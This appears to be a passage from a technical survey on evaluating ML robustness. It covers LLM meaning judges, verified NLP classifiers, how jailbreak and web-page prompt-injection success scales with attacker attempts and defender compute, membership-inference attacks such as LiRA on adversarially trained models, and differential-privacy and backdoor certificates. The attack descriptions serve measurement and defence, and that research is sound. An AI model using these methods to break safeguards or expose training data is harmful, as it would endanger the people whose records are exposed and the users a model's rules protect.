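Recent papers often use a language model to decide whether a change preserves meaning. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) checked two such judges against human labels for 529 edited reviews. In 89 of these, the edit had failed to change the label as intended. The judges rejected 84% of the failures, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits.

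The paper also planted known errors in edits that both judges had accepted. At most 10% of the texts with a changed occupation or garbled words passed a second time, compared with between 52% and 88% of those with a changed minor fact. The acceptance rule allows small changes of meaning by design, and some of the planted changes were trivial. A language-model judge therefore also has a similarity threshold, set by its instructions. A rule that suits restaurant reviews could be dangerous for medical text, where one number may be the only fact that matters.

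If a program barely changes the text, a judge will find that nearly every result keeps its meaning. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording test inputs, therefore reports edit distance alongside the judge's verdict to confirm that the text changed. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) still reports older measures, including sentence-encoder similarity, the share of words changed and the number of queries.

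Human checks remain necessary because a language-model judge is also a neural network. An attacker who searches for texts that the judge accepts may find some that fool it too, as with LPIPS, the learned distance for images.

### Putting a threshold into a proof

A complete verifier needs a region of numbers to check, and a set of sentences with the same meaning isn't one. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, get around this by building the region from examples. Their classifier recognises questions such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", so that a system can always answer them honestly. The method has four steps:

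1. Generate variants of the sentence with typos, changed words or new phrasing.
2. Use a separate language model to turn each sentence into a vector, here with 30 numbers.
3. Find the lowest and highest value of each number across the variants. These limits define a box.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box.

The safeNLP benchmark applies this method to questions about a chatbot's identity and to medical queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, it has 1,080 boxes and two small networks with 128 hidden neurons each, and verifiers get 20 seconds per box.

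A simpler region is a cube in which each number stays within ε of its original value. This turns a similarity threshold on sentence vectors directly into a perturbation budget.

Both kinds of region only approximate the set of sentences with the same meaning. Suppose each vector had two numbers, and a question and its two variants had the vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.6). The box would run from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.4 to 0.6. Its corner (0.1, 0.4) may not correspond to any sentence, so the verifier could waste computation on it or fail because of it. A good paraphrase at (0.35, 0.5) would fall outside the box and get no guarantee. If each vector had 30 numbers, a handful of sentences would define a box with over a billion corners.

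A sentence with a different meaning can also fall inside the box. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message that ended by asking whether the listener was human. One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. If its vector lies in the box, the proof guarantees that this sentence gets the wrong answer.

Casadio and colleagues measure the gap with two percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions that the verifier proves, and generalisability is the share of newly generated variants whose vectors fall inside at least one region. For the chatbot questions, they use both ERAN, an incomplete verifier that can fail to prove true properties, and Marabou, a complete one.

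| Region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Marabou, after adversarial training | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | not given | not given | 1.95% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 12.17% | 38.47% |
| Boxes around word-level variants | 1.80% | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |

The smallest cubes have a high proof rate but contain almost no new sentences. Boxes built from variants have a higher proof rate and contain more new sentences than cubes of similar volume, so their shape helps as well as their size.

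The 47.67% is still a generous estimate of practical coverage. It counts variants in every box, including boxes the verifier couldn't prove. The new variants were also made by applying the same rules to the same original sentences, and real users will phrase things less predictably. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the vectors.

### Success as a function of attempts

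Some attackers write prompts to make a language model break its rules. Such a prompt doesn't have to resemble any original text, so researchers can't measure its distance from one. Instead, they measure effort by counting the attempts an attack takes, the computing each side uses, or the hours experts spend.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

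1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that resists 98% of single attempts has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 independent attempts, so most attackers who persist that long would succeed.

The single-attempt success rate doesn't determine how success grows with repeated attempts. If half of all forbidden requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the first-attempt rate is still 2%. After 50 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them, and that share can never pass 50%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which can make later attempts more effective. Plotting success against the number of attempts is therefore better than reporting a single rate.

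An average over many attacks can hide the most dangerous ones. To avoid this, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, use a score called goodness@0.1, which measures the average acceptability of the worst 10% of the model's answers to each forbidden request. If two of 40 attacks succeed completely and the other 38 fail, the ordinary average is 0.95, but the worst four answers average only 0.5.

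### Computing by the defender and the attacker

Zaremba and colleagues mainly study inference-time compute, the computing that a model uses while it works out an answer. They measure success as a function of two quantities:

S(a, d) = the share of answers that meet the attacker's goal

Here *a* is the attacker's resources and *d* is the defender's inference-time compute. Depending on the attack, *a* may be the length of the prompt, the number of attempts, the number of optimization steps or the number of instructions planted on a web page. These units have no common scale, so the curves for different attacks aren't directly comparable.

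The experiments used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. On arithmetic problems, where success is easy to define, attackers with more resources succeeded more often. But at any fixed level of resources, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose first, apparently because a model with very little compute couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either. In most settings, longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted on web pages to zero.

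The results for harmful requests were much less encouraging. An automated attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much compute the defender used. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the grading than to the model. The attacker often rewrote a request so that it no longer looked harmful, and the grader counted a general answer as a success even if it broke no rule. This explanation is plausible, but real safety policies are ambiguous in the same way, so the arithmetic results may not carry over to them. The definition of a harmful answer matters here as much as the similarity threshold does for altered text.

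The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the threat model. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models. But when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places where harmful material can appear. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra compute helps most when a model is already fairly robust. An attacker may also be able to make a model reason less, although a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning.

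The attacker's compute matters just as much. Howe and colleagues argue in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) that experiments with fixed compute support only limited conclusions, because changing the compute on either side could greatly alter the success rate. Zaremba and colleagues quote the paper's finding that larger models without defensive training are modestly but not reliably more robust. More attack compute improves attacks significantly and predictably, according to the summary in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026).

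Together, the two trends show which side benefits when both use more resources. Suppose doubling the defender's compute raises the effort an attacker needs to reach 50% success from 10 units to 40. The attacker's effort then grows faster than the defender's, so the defender benefits. If the attacker's effort rises only from 10 units to 12, the attacker benefits.

*Risk Under Pressure* puts different attacks on one scale by converting their queries into computing. Query counts alone can mislead. For example, suppose two hypothetical attacks target a model with 7 billion parameters. One uses 20 queries and a helper model with 70 billion parameters, and the other uses 200 queries and a helper with 1 billion. If all the texts have the same length, computing is roughly proportional to queries times total parameters. In billions of parameters, the totals are 20 × (7 + 70) = 1,540 and 200 × (7 +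 1) = 1,600, so the attacks need about the same computing despite the tenfold difference in queries. Query counts can also omit preparation. *RL-ATTACK* reports queries to the target during the attack but not those used beforehand to train the attacker on cheaper models.

The resulting risk-compute curve plots the attacker's success rate against the compute used. It resembles a robustness curve with compute in place of distance, and it has the same weakness because a better attack could reach the same success rate with less compute. In *Risk Under Pressure*, the benefit of a larger model also varied with the type of attack, so one curve can't represent every type.

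### Human attempts and expert hours

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of inference-time compute, without telling them the level. The testers continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest compute) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest compute) |
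|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

With only 20 successes per level, the averages are rough. If every attempt at a level had the same independent chance of success, the gap between the lowest and highest levels would be about twice its standard error, so that gap is probably real. The differences between the middle three levels could easily be due to chance.

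Counting attempts also leaves out the time spent between them. Expert hours measure the working time skilled people need to find a successful prompt, including planning and studying failures. If one team succeeds after 200 quick attempts in two hours and another after 20 careful attempts in 40 hours, the second team needed a tenth of the attempts but 20 times the hours.

The number of hours depends heavily on the experts' skill, their tools and their access to the model, so it is comparable only between tests that keep these the same. Unsuccessful work has to count too. If five experts spend 40 hours each and find nothing, the result is "more than 200 hours". Leaving that test out of an average would make the model look easier to break than it is.

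Expert hours measure the effort needed to find an attack, which can be much greater than the effort needed to reuse it. Once someone shares a working prompt, the next attacker may need only minutes. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of how often reuse works. Even at the highest compute level, about one in five prompts found at other levels still succeeded.

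## What training for robustness does to the privacy of training data

A model can reveal information about people in its training data even if it never outputs their records. A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, correctly guessing that someone's record was used reveals that person's diagnosis. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that training a model to resist adversarial examples can make these guesses much more accurate.

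### Guessing who was in the training data

The simplest attack relies on the fact that models usually fit their training data better than new data. The attacker calculates the model's loss on a record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. Take ten invented records, half of them from the training data:

| Group | Loss on each record |
|---|---|
| Members | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 |
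| Non-members | 0.03, 0.20, 0.60, 1.10, 2.30 |

With a threshold of 0.15, the attack flags four of the five members and one of the five non-members. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 80% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, two summary measures follow:

attack accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

membership advantage = 2 × (attack accuracy − 50%) = TPR − FPR

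Here the accuracy is 80% and the advantage is 60%. Guessing at random would give 50% and zero.

With a threshold of 0.025, the attack flags only two members, so its accuracy falls to 70%, but it flags no non-members. Recent papers therefore report the TPR at a very low FPR, often 0.1%. At that FPR, the TPR is the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in 1,000.

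Two attacks with equal accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack P identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack Q has a 50.25% chance of being right about each person. Both have an expected accuracy of 50.25% and an advantage of 0.5%, but attack P reveals with certainty that ten people were in the training data, while attack Q reveals very little about anyone.

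The same two rates give an empirical lower bound on the privacy budget ε_DP, the number that sets how much one record may affect a model under differential privacy. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, a software package from Meta, use the formula

ε_DP ≥ the larger of ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) and ln((TNR − δ) / FNR)

TNR and FNR are the true and false negative rates, and δ is a small allowance for failure in the definition of differential privacy. The bound distinguishes attacks P and Q, while accuracy does not. If δ is zero, attack Q gives a bound of only ln(50.25/49.75), or 0.01. Attack P flags 1% of members with certainty and no non-members. Zero false alarms among 1,000 people is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, so a cautious bound for P is roughly ln(1/0.3), or 1.2.

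### Why adversarial training might leak more

Adversarial training uses attacked versions of the training images, so the model learns to keep its prediction the same throughout a region around each original image. This gives each image more influence on the model. If this stability doesn't carry over to new images, the model behaves differently near its training data, and an attacker can look for that difference.

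The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fits this description. On unaltered images, it correctly classifies 99.99% of the training set and 87.25% of the test set, a gap of about 13 points. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, it correctly classifies 96.08% and 46.61%, a gap of about 49 points.

Song and colleagues also tested influence directly by retraining the network six times, each time leaving out ten training images, one from each class. They measured how much the model's confidence on the omitted images changed, and found a larger change with adversarial training than with ordinary training. This supports the proposed mechanism, although 60 images from one dataset is a small sample.

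### Six defences on three datasets

Song and colleagues tested three defences that train on attacked images and three that minimise a proved bound on the loss. The first three are standard adversarial training with PGD, a distributional version that penalises large changes instead of forbidding them, and TRADES. The other three calculate the bound by duality (a method from optimisation), abstract interpretation or interval bound propagation (IBP).

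The datasets were Yale Face (photographs of 38 people under different lighting), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The L-infinity budget was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the others. Song and colleagues used three attacks, each of which guesses "member" if the model's confidence in the correct class exceeds a threshold:

1. The standard attack uses the confidence on the unaltered image.
2. The second attack runs PGD on the image first and uses the confidence on the result.
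3. The third attack uses the lowest confidence that a verifier can't rule out within the budget. It works only on models trained with proved bounds.

The table gives the accuracy of the best of these attacks on each model.

| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.85% | 57.12% | 57.43% |
| PGD | 68.83% | 64.49% | 75.67% |
| Distributional | 64.07% | 59.49% | 67.16% |
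| TRADES | 65.59% | 58.83% | 67.08% |
| Duality bounds | 64.48% | 50.58% | not tested |
| Abstract interpretation | 67.05% | 50.79% | not tested |
| IBP | 76.05% | 52.67% | not tested |

On Yale Face, the advantage rises from 11.70% with ordinary training to 52.10% with IBP, about 4.5 times as high. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it rises to at most 2 and 3.5 times its ordinary level, respectively. These ratios are large partly because the ordinary models leak little. Each ratio is also for the defence that leaks most on its dataset, not a typical one.

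The amount of leakage measured depends on the attack used. On CIFAR-10, the standard attack, which uses unaltered images, reaches 74.89% against the PGD-trained model, and altering the images adds less than a percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard attack reaches only 58.32%, barely more than against the ordinary model. Nearly all the extra leakage there appears only when the attacker alters the images, so an audit limited to unaltered images would have missed it.

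The attacker doesn't need to know the exact training budget. Against the Yale Face models trained at 8/255, the second attack worked best at 9/255 or 10/255. In a more elaborate attack, Song and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 image towards each of the nine wrong classes and trained a small network to recognise members from the model's nine responses. It was the most accurate attack in every class, ranging from 68.88% for cars to 90.57% for cats.

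Adversarial training also raised the advantage on non-image data, from 10.72% to 20.26% for smartphone sensor readings of people walking, sitting or lying down.

Song and colleagues say that all six defences increase the privacy risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the three models trained with proved bounds leaked less than the ordinary model. These three fitted their training data poorly, with between 75% and 90% accuracy on unaltered training images, so they had little to leak. Training with duality bounds on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is small enough to fit well, raised attack accuracy from 71.50% to as much as 78.50%. At larger perturbation budgets the model no longer fitted even that reduced set well, and attack accuracy fell again.

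### Robustness or overfitting?

These exceptions suggest that the leak comes from how closely a model fits its training data, not from robustness itself. Song and colleagues tested this by applying PGD to only part of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Share of training images attacked | Robust accuracy, training set | Robust accuracy, test set | Gap | Best attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 57.43% |
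| Half | 75.85% | 43.23% | 32.6 points | 67.20% |
| Three quarters | 88.34% | 45.66% | 42.7 points | 72.22% |
| All | 96.08% | 46.61% | 49.5 points | 75.67% |

Going from half to all of the images raises robust accuracy on the test set by only 3.4 points, but raises attack accuracy by 8.5 points. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changes, at 87.78% and 87.25%. Most of the extra fitting therefore increases privacy leakage rather than robustness on the test set.

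Training with a larger perturbation budget also leaked more about the training data. Attack accuracy was 66.54% for a model trained at 2/255, 72.43% at 4/255 and 75.67% at 8/255. Song and colleagues conclude that more robust models leak more. But the gap between training and test robustness, measured at each model's own budget, also grew from 18 to 49 points, so this experiment can't show whether the robustness or the gap caused the larger leak.

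The results for model capacity are consistent with the overfitting explanation. Wider networks fitted the attacked training images better and leaked more. With IBP on Yale Face, leakage first rose with width and then fell, because the bounds in the widest networks were so loose that training worked less well.

Song and colleagues ran the clearest test, adding a penalty that improves robustness on new images by making the network produce similar scores for unaltered and attacked images.

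| Dataset | Penalty | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Best attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | No | 96.69% | 77.63% | 68.83% |
| Yale Face | Yes | 94.75% | 88.52% | 63.14% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 90.88% | 68.06% | 64.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 86.98% | 78.65% | 51.49% |

On both datasets, the model became more robust and leaked less about its training data. The Fashion-MNIST model even leaked less than the ordinary one, on which the attack was 57.12% accurate and whose robust accuracy was about 4%. This is good evidence that robustness doesn't have to reduce privacy, although the penalty lowered clean accuracy by about four points. On Yale Face, the attack's advantage against the improved model was still more than twice its advantage against the ordinary one. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental.

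### What theory predicts as data grows

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, studies the question in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. There are two classes, and each feature of a record follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its mean is μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier trains on n records. Hayes measures leakage by the loss gap, the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records:

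ordinary gap = c × exp(−nμ² / 2σ²)

adversarial gap = c × [exp(−n(μ − ε)² / 2σ²) + exp(−n(μ + ε)² / 2σ²) − exp(−nμ² / 2σ²)]

The factor c is the same in both formulas and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

With μ = σ = 1 and a budget of ε = 0.5, the gap for four training records is 0.054 under ordinary training and 0.192 under adversarial training, in units that depend only on the number of features and the limit on the weights. With nine records, the gaps are 0.003 and 0.083. More data reduces both gaps, but it reduces the adversarial gap by a much smaller proportion. Hayes proves that for any budget below μ, adversarial training has the larger gap once the number of records, n, passes a threshold, which is about 1.1 in this example.

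At ε = 2μ, however, two terms in the second formula cancel, and the adversarial gap is smaller than the ordinary one for every n. This proves that adversarial training can reduce overfitting, but the case is artificial because an attacker with a budget of 2μ can turn a typical record of one class into a typical record of the other, so the correct label would change too. Hayes accepts that "adversarial example" is a misnomer in this case.

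Hayes trained networks on different amounts of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data at a realistic perturbation budget of 8/255. Leakage fell as the training set grew, but more slowly for the adversarially trained networks, as the theory predicts. With only 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained networks leaked less than ordinary ones, but few people would deploy an image classifier trained on so little data. At ordinary training-set sizes they leaked more, so the practical lesson is close to that of the 2019 paper.

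### The likelihood-ratio attack

Hayes, like Song and colleagues, used the same threshold for every record, or at most one per class. This ignores that some images are easier to classify than others. A model may be very confident about a typical photograph of a lorry that it has never seen, and less confident about an odd one from its training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves membership inference.

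The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, does this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target:

1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them include the record in question.
2. Record each model's confidence p in the record's correct class, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that didn't.
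4. Convert the target model's confidence in the same way, and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio suggests membership.

Suppose the target model is 99% confident about two different images, a logit of about 4.6. For an unusual image, models that trained on it average 5 and the others average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy image, the averages are 5 and 4.8 with the same standard deviation, so the ratio is about 0.94 and the same confidence provides almost no evidence.

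Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, compared LiRA with older attacks on ordinary CIFAR-100 models:

| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence, one threshold | 75.62% | 0.08% |
| Loss, one threshold | 75.48% | 0.14% |
| Loss adjusted for each image's difficulty | 76.42% | 19.09% |
| LiRA | 80.31% | 25.71% |

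The first and third attacks differ by less than a point in accuracy, but the third finds over 200 times as many members at the low false positive rate. Hayes justified using a single threshold by showing that separate thresholds changed accuracy by less than half a point, but comparing accuracy couldn't reveal a difference like this one.

Melis and colleagues report a similar mismatch. With seven shadow models on CIFAR-10, LiRA was 57.4% accurate but had an empirical ε_DP of 2.37 at the threshold that finds 1% of members. At that threshold, the attack flags members nearly 11 times as often as non-members. Their software bases its final figures on the upper end of a confidence interval, so these may be too high.

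LiRA's main drawback is computing time. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), it typically needs dozens of shadow models, while a newer attack, RMIA, has comparable power with far fewer. RMIA compares the record with many others from the same population. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, combine the two approaches and report a true positive rate more than 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks at low false positive rates. Because a stronger attack can reveal more leakage, any measured leak is a lower bound on the true one.

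### LiRA on adversarially trained models

Li and colleagues also applied LiRA to adversarially trained networks, partly updating the 2019 results. For each training method, they trained 128 networks, each on about 30,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One of the methods, AWP, alters the network's weights as well as the images during training, so that the model depends less on exact weight values.

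| Dataset and training | Clean test accuracy | LiRA accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.8% | 63.34% | 8.20% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.2% | 78.82% | 23.78% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.0% | 77.21% | 17.88% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 82.6% | 72.13% | 10.58% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.3% | 83.17% | 34.17% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 51.3% | 93.62% | 68.63% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 49.0% | 92.19% | 60.23% |
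| CIFAR-100, AWP | 54.4% | 88.10% | 39.92% |

Every adversarially trained model leaks more than the ordinary model on the same dataset, which agrees with the main finding of 2019. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raises the advantage from 26.7% to 57.6%, a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.5 in the earlier paper. The factor is smaller mainly because LiRA detects much more leakage in the ordinary model, although the networks and the amount of training data also differ. Measured by TPR at 0.1% FPR, leakage increases by a factor of 2.9 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on CIFAR-100.

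No published study appears to have used LiRA to repeat the full 2019 comparison. The ratios of 4.5 for Yale Face and 2 for Fashion-MNIST, and all the results for training with proved bounds, still come from the older attacks.

The AWP results suggest that the leak depends on the training method, not on robustness itself. On CIFAR-10, AWP has about the same clean accuracy as PGD training but less than half the TPR, and it fits its training images less closely (93.2% against 99.2%). Li and colleagues conclude that among adversarially trained models, stronger robustness doesn't necessarily mean more leakage. Croce and colleagues also found mixed results among RobustBench models.

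Overfitting, measured as the gap between training and test accuracy, doesn't fully explain the leakage either. Across ordinary CIFAR-10 models trained with different data augmentations, the correlation between this gap and leakage was 0.71 for the simple confidence attack but only 0.22 for LiRA. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing raised both test accuracy, from 70.3% to 72.2%, and the TPR, from 34.17% to 39.21%.

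Li and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to memorization. An image's memorization score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when the image is left out of training. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. Adversarial training generally raised these scores on CIFAR-100. This is more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism than the 60 images in the 2019 test.

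### How serious the threat is in practice

Two papers from 2026 argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger of membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested LiRA with 256 shadow models but made the attack harder in three ways. The target models used standard techniques against overfitting, the attacker had to set the threshold using shadow models alone, and only a small share of the candidate records were in the training set.

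Better training had a large effect, and privacy and accuracy improved together, as the first two columns of results show. The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on test images divided by the average loss on training images.

| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.63% | 10.27% | 71.0 |
| With techniques against overfitting | 94.09% | 2.72% | 1.88 |
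| Also pretrained on ImageNet | 97.00% | 0.52% | 1.36 |

The share of members matters because it determines how often an accusation is right. If π is that share, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

An attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99% when half the candidates are members, 92% when one in ten is, and 50% when one in 100 is. With realistic thresholds and one candidate in ten a member, LiRA's average precision was 99.5% on the baseline CIFAR-10 models, 90.9% on the better-trained ones and 70.8% on the pretrained ones.

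The attack also flagged different records from run to run. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds. At a target FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 records in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of records by risk was more stable, with two runs sharing on average 330 of their 500 highest-risk records.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) reviewed 61 combinations of attack and dataset from influential papers. Of the 37 with enough information to compare training and test accuracy, 27 used models whose training accuracy was more than ten points higher. Only 16 of the 61 reached 95% precision when one in ten of the records tested was a training member. No attack met all of the review's conditions, which also required a competitive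 model and modest computation.

Some of those conditions are stricter than a privacy risk requires. The review counts any attack that trains two or more extra models as too computationally demanding, but a company auditing its own model can train them, and so can a determined attacker if the model is small. Guesses with 80% precision would also be enough to harm someone if they were about who is on a list of psychiatric patients. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer accept that such guesses could provide leads for further investigation.

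Neither paper tested adversarially trained models, and the reassuring results may not carry over to them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the training accuracy of PGD-trained networks exceeded their test accuracy by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 48 points on CIFAR-100, well above the review's limit of ten. Such gaps may reflect careless training when ordinary models are tested in a laboratory, but adversarial training itself commonly produces them. A useful next experiment would combine adversarial training with pretraining and strong measures against overfitting, then run LiRA with realistic thresholds.

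Resistance to membership inference also doesn't guarantee resistance to other privacy attacks. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a face recognition model to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. They trained one model on randomly shuffled labels. It memorised these labels with 99.6% accuracy but classified only 0.1% of test images correctly. Checking whether the model predicts a record's label would reveal almost perfectly whether the record was in the training data, but the attempts to reconstruct faces failed.

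Robustness and privacy still conflicted on this measure, but for a different reason. Models that resist adversarial examples rely more on features that people can see, and these features help an attacker reconstruct a recognisable face. Across several defences against reconstruction, those that leaked less also had lower robust accuracy, and the relationship was almost linear (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Torp and colleagues trained a model to rely on features that small perturbations can disrupt. The share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the model became more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

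## What private training does to robustness

Training a model to resist adversarial examples often makes it leak more about its training data. Researchers have also asked whether training with differential privacy (DP), the standard way to protect that data, makes a model easier to fool.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training procedure M that involves some randomness is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

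P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller privacy budget ε_DP gives a stricter guarantee. At ε_DP = 2, adding someone's record can make any outcome at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from an allowance for failure, δ, which is often 0.00001.

This puts a ceiling on membership inference. If S contains all the models that would lead the attacker to guess "member", the inequality becomes

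true positive rate ≤ e^(ε_DP) × false positive rate + δ

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find at most about 0.74% of members when ε_DP is 2, and 2% when it is 3. Li and colleagues' attack found 8.2% of members at the same false positive rate in ordinary CIFAR-10 models. When ε_DP is 8, the limit is 2,981 times the false positive rate, so the guarantee alone rules out very little, although real attacks may find far fewer members than it allows.

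### DP-SGD, step by step

The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent:

1. Pick a random batch of training records.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record, which gives the change to the model's parameters that this record calls for.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a set length C, the clip norm, to exactly C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise to every coordinate. The noise has a standard deviation of C times a number called the noise multiplier.
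5. Divide by the batch size, multiply by the learning rate, and update the parameters.
6. Repeat, while a program called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total ε_DP.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and two records have the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), with lengths of 5 and 0.5. Clipping shortens the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged, so the sum is (0.9, 1.2). With a noise multiplier of 2, the noise would usually be larger than this sum. In a batch of 1,024 records, clipped gradients that point the same way can add up to a length of 1,024. But training adds noise to the gradient for every parameter, so in a network with a million parameters the noise has a total length of about 2,000. Private training is therefore easier when it adjusts fewer parameters.

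The noise multiplier, the batch size and the number of steps determine ε_DP. The clip norm C and the learning rate don't affect it, because the noise grows in proportion to C and the learning rate only rescales a result that is already private. Bu and Zhang (2022) build much of their case on this point in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*. Two models trained with different clip norms or learning rates can have exactly the same privacy guarantee but very different robustness.

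### Three guarantees from the same mathematics

The DP inequality limits how much the output distribution of a random process can shift when its input changes. Researchers apply it to different processes and different input changes, so it is easy to mistake one guarantee for another.

| Guarantee | What may change | Where the randomness is | What stays stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of training records | One training record | Training | The distribution of trained models |
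| Certificate against altered test inputs | The input, within a set distance | Prediction | The majority vote over noisy inputs |
| Certificate against altered training data | Up to R training records | Training | The majority vote over many trained models |

Only the privacy guarantee protects the people whose records are in the training data. Randomized smoothing, for example, adds noise to test inputs, so a smoothed network can still memorise its training records.

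The certificate against altered training data covers attacks that tamper with a dataset before training. Suppose a developer trains many models with DP-SGD on the same data, and 99% of them label a picture "cat" and 1% "dog". If ε_DP is 2 and δ is zero, altering one record can raise the share for "dog" to at most 7.4%, so "cat" still wins. Under the simplest rule, ε_DP doubles when two records change. The share for "dog" could then reach 54.6%, so "cat" is no longer guaranteed to win.

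*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces this simple rule with a much tighter calculation, which tracks the smallest valid δ for every ε_DP and treats each mix of added and removed records separately. It also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test input. The method adds noise during training and again at prediction, then combines the two guarantees into one certificate. The paper demonstrates these certificates on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The main drawback is computing time, because estimating the vote takes many trained models and covering R altered records takes R + 1 separate calculations.

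The same framework covers a method that adds no noise to training. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into N parts and trains one model on each, so one altered record can affect only one vote. In DP terms, its δ is 1/N. With 100 parts that is 1%, which can be good enough to certify a vote but would be a thousand times weaker than the usual δ as a privacy guarantee, because each person's record goes into one model's training with no protection. Even when all the models come from DP-SGD, releasing the votes of hundreds of them uses far more privacy budget than releasing one.

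### Drawing a privacy-robustness curve

A privacy-robustness curve plots robust or certified accuracy against ε_DP. Making one takes five steps:

1. Fix the network, the perturbation budget and the attack or certification method.
2. Choose several values of ε_DP, and include a model without privacy for comparison.
3. At each value, work out the noise multiplier, retrain, and search again for the best learning rate and clip norm.
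4. Measure clean accuracy and robust or certified accuracy on test images.
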